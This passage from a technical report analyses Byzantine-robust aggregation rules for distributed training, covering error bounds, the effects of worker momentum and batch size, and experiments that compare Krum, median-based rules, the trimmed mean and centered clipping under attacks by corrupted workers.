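Part of the error arises because x̄ is a noisy estimate of g, but this noise does little harm because it averages out over the rounds and smaller steps reduce its effect further. The aggregation rule's own error is more serious because it can point the same way in every round. Ruan and colleagues show that, when workers share a data distribution and their gradients have variance σ², an (f,κ)-robust rule can leave an average squared gradient of order κσ² however long training lasts. With one attacker among 100 workers, κσ² is about 0.01σ² for the trimmed mean and 0.98σ² for the coordinate-wise median.

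Worker momentum reduces the noise before it reaches the server. In each round, worker i sends

mᵢ = (1 − β) · (new gradient) + β · (previous mᵢ),

which is a running average over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. As long as the model hardly moves, the variance of this average is σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), or one nineteenth of σ² for β = 0.9. But the older gradients belong to older parameters, so the model has to move slowly for the average to be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set 1 − β = 8Lη and shrink both sides as T grows. The noise that reaches the rule then tends to zero, and the average squared gradient is of order

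√((σ²/T) · (1/n + cδ)).

Without attackers, this is the usual rate for distributed SGD, σ/√(nT). With attackers, training needs about 1 + cδn times as many rounds to reach the same value. The table gives this factor for 100 workers, using the exact coefficients of the two rules and c = κn/(2f).

| Byzantine workers | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 61 |

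These factors compare guarantees, and real training may be faster than guaranteed. They also show that a rule that fails the criterion can still converge with identical data and enough momentum, more slowly but without a lasting error. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem that Krum and the medians fail to reach the optimum, because that theorem concerns training without momentum.

Adding workers helps little once n is well above 1/δ. For δ = 0.1 and c = 1, going from 100 workers to 10,000 reduces the number of rounds by only 9%. Correcting for the age of the old gradients helps more, because it improves the dependence on T from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3).

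Larger mini-batches also reduce noise, but if the total number of gradient computations is fixed, doubling the batch halves the number of rounds. Yang, Shi and Li minimised the 2021 bound under this constraint in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) and found that the best batch size grows with the Byzantine fraction δ. With 100 workers and c = 1, raising δ from 1% to 20% makes the best batch about six times larger. In their experiments, momentum alone did not prevent a significant loss of accuracy under attack. Large batches lowered accuracy even without attackers. To counter this, they rescaled the aggregated vector to length 1 before each step.

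### What different data leave behind

Momentum and larger batches do not bring the workers' true gradients closer together. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an error of order cδG² remains when the workers' data differ, and that no method can reduce the error below order δG².

A small example shows why. In a model with one parameter w, suppose (1 − δ)n workers always report the gradient w and the other δn always report w − a. If those δn workers are Byzantine, the true gradient is w. If everyone is honest, it is w − δa. Wherever the server stops, the squared gradient is at least (δa)²/4 in one of the two cases. In the all-honest case, G² = δ(1 − δ)a², so this amounts to

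‖g‖² ≥ δG² / (4(1 − δ)).

Keeping records doesn't help the server here. The attackers behave exactly like honest workers with unusual data, in every round.

When workers compute gradients on all their data, the inequality at the start of this section limits the squared gradient to at most κG² in the long run. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* gives a lower limit of ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G² for any method. The trimmed mean has κ = f/(n − 2f), so its guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible. With one attacker among 100 workers, it allows a squared gradient of about 0.01G², compared with 0.98G² for the coordinate-wise median. This is the criterion's clearest prediction, because longer training cannot make up the difference.

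### When disagreement grows with the gradient

A fixed limit G² is often unrealistic, because even in simple linear regression the workers' gradients can move arbitrarily far apart as the parameters move away from the optimum. In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues analysed training under a weaker assumption, which allows the mean squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and g to be as large as G² + B²‖g‖².

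With full gradients, the squared error of a round is then at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². Moving the part with ‖g‖² to the left-hand side of the averaged inequality gives

(1 − κB²) · average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + κG².

The lasting error is κG²/(1 − κB²), and the guarantee holds only if κB² is below 1. With one attacker among 100 workers, the guarantee holds for B² up to 98 with the trimmed mean, but only to just above 1 with the coordinate-wise median. With mini-batches, Ruan and colleagues obtain the following limits, up to constants.

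| Training method | Lasting squared gradient |
|---|---|
| Without worker momentum | (κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²) |
| With worker momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

Both limits are provably tight. For any κ, one can construct a training problem and a rule with that coefficient for which the error is this large. The constructed rule errs as much as κ allows, always in a harmful direction. A better guarantee therefore cannot rest on κ alone, though a particular rule, such as the geometric median, may still do better on the gradients of a real model.

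Training can reach the optimum despite attackers and differing data if the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data. All the honest gradients then vanish at the same parameters, so G = 0. The honest vectors move closer together during training, and attackers can distort the aggregate less and less, provided that the rule adapts to the shrinking spread. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence in this case if B² is below 1/(60cδ). For c = 1 and δ = 0.01, B² must be below 1.67, which allows only limited differences between the workers' data.

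### Small biases that add up

An aggregator that satisfies the criterion is still vulnerable to small pushes that add up over many rounds. Wildly wrong vectors are easy to neutralise, but the more effective attacks of 2019 and 2020 kept their vectors within the normal spread of honest gradients and pushed slightly in the same direction every round, so that no single round looked suspicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a large class of methods cannot avoid this. It contains every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in each round. All the rules in this report belong to it when the workers send plain gradients. So does centered clipping that starts from the previous output, since it remembers the output but not who sent what. For any such method, there is a problem with curvature at least μ on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by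 an amount of order

δσ²/μ.

The proof extends the argument for the one-round limit to a whole training run. It uses a model with one parameter w and sets p = δ/6. In the all-honest world, each worker reports μw − σ/√p with probability p and μw otherwise. The noise has variance at most σ², and the loss is lowest at w = σ√p/μ. In the attacked world, honest workers always report μw, so the loss is lowest at w = 0. The Byzantine workers imitate the all-honest world by sending μw − σ/√p as often as it would occur there.

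The imitation works if the number of unusual reports never exceeds δn. Karimireddy and colleagues show that this holds in all T rounds with probability at least one half if δn ≥ 4(1 + log T). For a thousand rounds, 32 attackers are enough, and for a million rounds, 60. When the imitation works, a server that ignores workers' identities receives the same data in both worlds and has to stop at the same w. Even if that w is midway between the two minima, the expected excess loss is at least δσ²/(96μ) in one of the worlds.

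Without momentum, a rule that meets the criterion achieves an error of the same order as this limit. It leaves a squared gradient norm of order cδσ², which corresponds to an excess loss of order cδσ²/μ. The criterion thus identifies the best rules among those that ignore worker identities, but even these leave an error that does not shrink as training continues.

### How momentum exposes the attackers

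The two worlds differ in who sends the unusual values. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, 60 possibly Byzantine, and σ = 1. Then p = 0.01, so about ten workers per round report a gradient shifted by −10. In the all-honest world, each worker does this about once every hundred rounds. In the attacked world, the same 60 workers take turns, so each does it about once every six rounds.

With enough momentum, each worker's running average settles near its long-term mean. In the all-honest world, all 1,000 averages are shifted by about −0.1. In the attacked world, 940 are not shifted and 60 are shifted by about −1.67. A robust rule now returns nearly the right answer in both worlds. It has no list of suspects and treats each round separately, but the workers' running averages already include information from earlier rounds.

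Momentum on the server does not have this effect. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* keeps the running average at the server, which suits devices that take part only occasionally. But the server averages outputs that no longer identify individual workers, so the lower bound still applies.

Avoiding the lower bound also requires the same workers to remain Byzantine. If the set of Byzantine workers could change every round, the bound would hold for every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can return under a new name. That is harder in open volunteer projects, where hundreds of machines join and leave during a run.

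"Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization" (2021) tested momentum by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most runs, and eleven were in runs with one of the attacks. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centered clipping, lost much accuracy to an attack whose effect accumulates over rounds. Momentum generally improved every rule and brought centered clipping close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Centered clipping's accuracy also hardly changed as the clipping radius varied from 0.1 to 1,000, although the proven error bound depends strongly on the radius.

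Ruan and colleagues separated the effects of noise from those of differences between workers' data more cleanly, using 17 workers, images of handwritten digits and no attackers. Their results matched what the formulas for the lasting error predict. When workers had similar data and used one image per batch, training without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, while training with momentum nearly matched it. When the data was very uneven across workers and each batch had 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and both versions stayed below plain averaging.

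### Majority rules on uneven data

The results of the 2021 test on unbalanced digit images fit the criterion's predictions well. Krum and both median rules stopped near 75% accuracy because they learned only the two largest classes, while centered clipping lost no accuracy. Larger batches would have fixed the failures of Krum and the medians, because the workers had the same data distribution.

In the 2022 version of their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by label before dividing them among the workers, so that larger batches could not help. One experiment used 20 honest workers and classes of very unequal size. Another used classes of equal size and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers carried out a "mimic" attack, in which they all copy what one honest worker sends. The server cannot filter out this attack, because every vector it receives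 matches one from an honest worker. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with bucketing in pairs.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
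| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

When the workers had similar data, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy without attackers and at least 90.3% under the mimic attack, even without bucketing. The large drops in accuracy therefore come from combining a rule that favors the majority with data that differs across workers.

Plain averaging does well in all four columns because attackers who copy an honest worker's vector only give that worker too much weight. An attacker who sends arbitrary vectors would ruin the average. The criterion also does not rank the three failing rules. In the table, Krum is the best of them without attackers and by far the worst under the mimic attack.

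When there are no attackers, the theory recommends buckets much larger than pairs of workers. A single bucket with all 20 workers would then return the plain average. Pairs still recovered most of the loss for the two medians, and the paper reports that they are sufficient in general.

### A passing rule that does worse than a failing one

The 2023 experiments of Allouah and colleagues fit the criterion less well. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and distributed the classes very unevenly among the workers. All workers used momentum with β = 0.9. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached during 800 steps, averaged over five runs, for whichever of five attacks did the most damage. The last column shows the robustness coefficient of the plain rule for these numbers of workers.

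| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing | κ of the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 | at least 1.89 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 | 1.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 | 0.44 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 | 1.60 to 2.09 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean rank in the order their coefficients predict, but the geometric median does not fit this pattern. It fails the criterion, and its coefficient is at least 3.6 times that of the trimmed mean, yet its worst result is about 30 points better. It beat the trimmed mean under four of the five attacks. When the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, it reached 93.94%, compared with 36.87% for the trimmed mean.

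Bucketing made the geometric median worse. Pairing 17 workers gives nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them, so the Byzantine fraction rises from 24% of workers to 44% of buckets. With nine buckets, trimming four values at each end leaves only the middle one, so the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median have identical results in that column.

### Why the order came out differently

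Part of the explanation is the size of δ. The criterion concerns how the error behaves as attackers become rare, but here they make up almost a quarter of the workers. The coordinate-wise median's coefficient is 96 times that of the trimmed mean when one worker in 100 is an attacker, but only 3.6 times when four in 17 are. Other features of the data can easily mask a difference of that size.

That explains why the gap should be small, but not why it is reversed. The reversal is probably because κ describes the worst possible inputs, which the experiment's inputs need not be. With data this uneven, a given digit may be common on only a few workers, and only they send large values for the parameters that recognise it. The trimmed mean drops the four largest and the four smallest values of every parameter, so it can remove these workers' contributions. The geometric median weights whole vectors,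 so it keeps those contributions if all honest workers are about equally far from the centre.

Mixing is even stronger evidence against reading κ as a forecast. The inputs of Bareilles and colleagues show that a rule with mixing has a coefficient of at least 4f/(n − 2f), here 1.78, four times that of the trimmed mean alone. Yet mixing raised the trimmed mean's worst result from 27% to 79%.

The data may also have been too uneven for any guarantee to apply. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* restates a proof that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the Byzantine fraction f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). Suppose the honest workers' gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, as they might be if each worker held a different kind of image. With 13 honest workers, the mean squared distance from the honest average is then 12 times the squared length of that average,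 which corresponds to B² = 12. The Byzantine fraction would have to be below 1/14, or about 7%, but it was 24% in the experiment.

### One attacker among eleven

Later experiments don't support the idea that the criterion becomes reliable once attackers are rare. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports that several earlier studies, including the one by Allouah and colleagues, clipped gradients to a fixed length before aggregating them. Fixed clipping destroys (f,κ)-robustness, so the tested methods were not quite the ones in the theorems, and the 2023 results are therefore weaker evidence about the rules themselves.

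The new experiments left out the clipping. With ten honest workers, one attacker and digit images split extremely unevenly among workers, the trimmed mean and the geometric median both fell to about 15% accuracy in the worst case, even with mixing. Both rules meet the criterion when combined with mixing. In the example with orthogonal gradients, ten honest workers give B² = 9, so the condition is f/n < 1/11, which one attacker among eleven workers violates.

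The paper's remedy is adaptive clipping, in which the server shortens the longest vectors to the length of the next longest. With eleven workers and f = 1, it shortens just one. Adaptive clipping raised the worst result above 85%, although it slightly worsens the guaranteed coefficient, from κ to κ + 2f/(n − 2f). The paper attributes the gain to the starting point of training. Standard starting parameters give moderate gradients, and adaptive clipping keeps the output no longer than the longest honest vector. With starting parameters five times larger, accuracy fell to about 10% with or without clipping.

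The CIFAR-10 experiments used 17 workers with one attacker and applied mixing throughout. The table gives the worst accuracy over the same kinds of attack.

| Rule, with mixing | Uneven data | Uneven data, adaptive clipping | Very uneven data | Very uneven data, adaptive clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

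Plain averaging without attackers reached 76.5% and 70%. The trimmed mean now clearly outperforms the geometric median without clipping, consistent with its smaller coefficient, but the two perform about the same with clipping. Runs with about 30 honest workers showed the same trends.

### Tests with more workers and with text

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* used far more workers, 500 for handwritten digits, of whom 30% or 40% were Byzantine. It adopted Krum as the default rule because Krum was fast and stable in a first comparison with the two medians. It then tested four attacks designed to get past robust rules. Krum failed completely under one attack, and under another its accuracy stayed at chance level for about 700 steps before rising to about 85%. The trimmed mean failed under two. Only centered clipping reached high accuracy under all four, although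 with a fixed radius it has no finite κ.

With 40% attackers, even the best possible coefficient is 2, and the coordinate-wise median's is 4.9. A guarantee that allows an error larger than the honest workers' own spread is little help in predicting which rule will work, so it is unsurprising that the ranking of the rules depends on the attack.

The same experiments qualify the advice to use worker momentum. On unevenly distributed photographs, methods with momentum at the workers degraded more than methods with momentum at the server, by about six points in one pair of comparisons. The paper attributes this to the workers' running averages drifting apart. Momentum also removes noise, which may move the geometric median towards the majority's value, as larger batches do. But in tests by Ruan and colleagues, momentum helped or made no difference.

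The paper's language experiment used 20 workers to train a small two-layer Transformer to classify the sentiment of short texts. When the workers had similar data and 40% were attackers, accuracy was 76.9% under a gradient-reversing attack, compared with 80.2% without an attack. When the workers' data was uneven and 30% were attackers, accuracy was between 72% and 76%. The experiment used Krum as the robust rule, so it does not show whether a rule that meets the criterion would have done better. The volunteer-trained language models of Agora and Covenant-72B relied on averaging, so they do not show this either. The evidence for and against the criterion's ranking of rules thus comes from image classifiers trained on a few standard datasets of small images.
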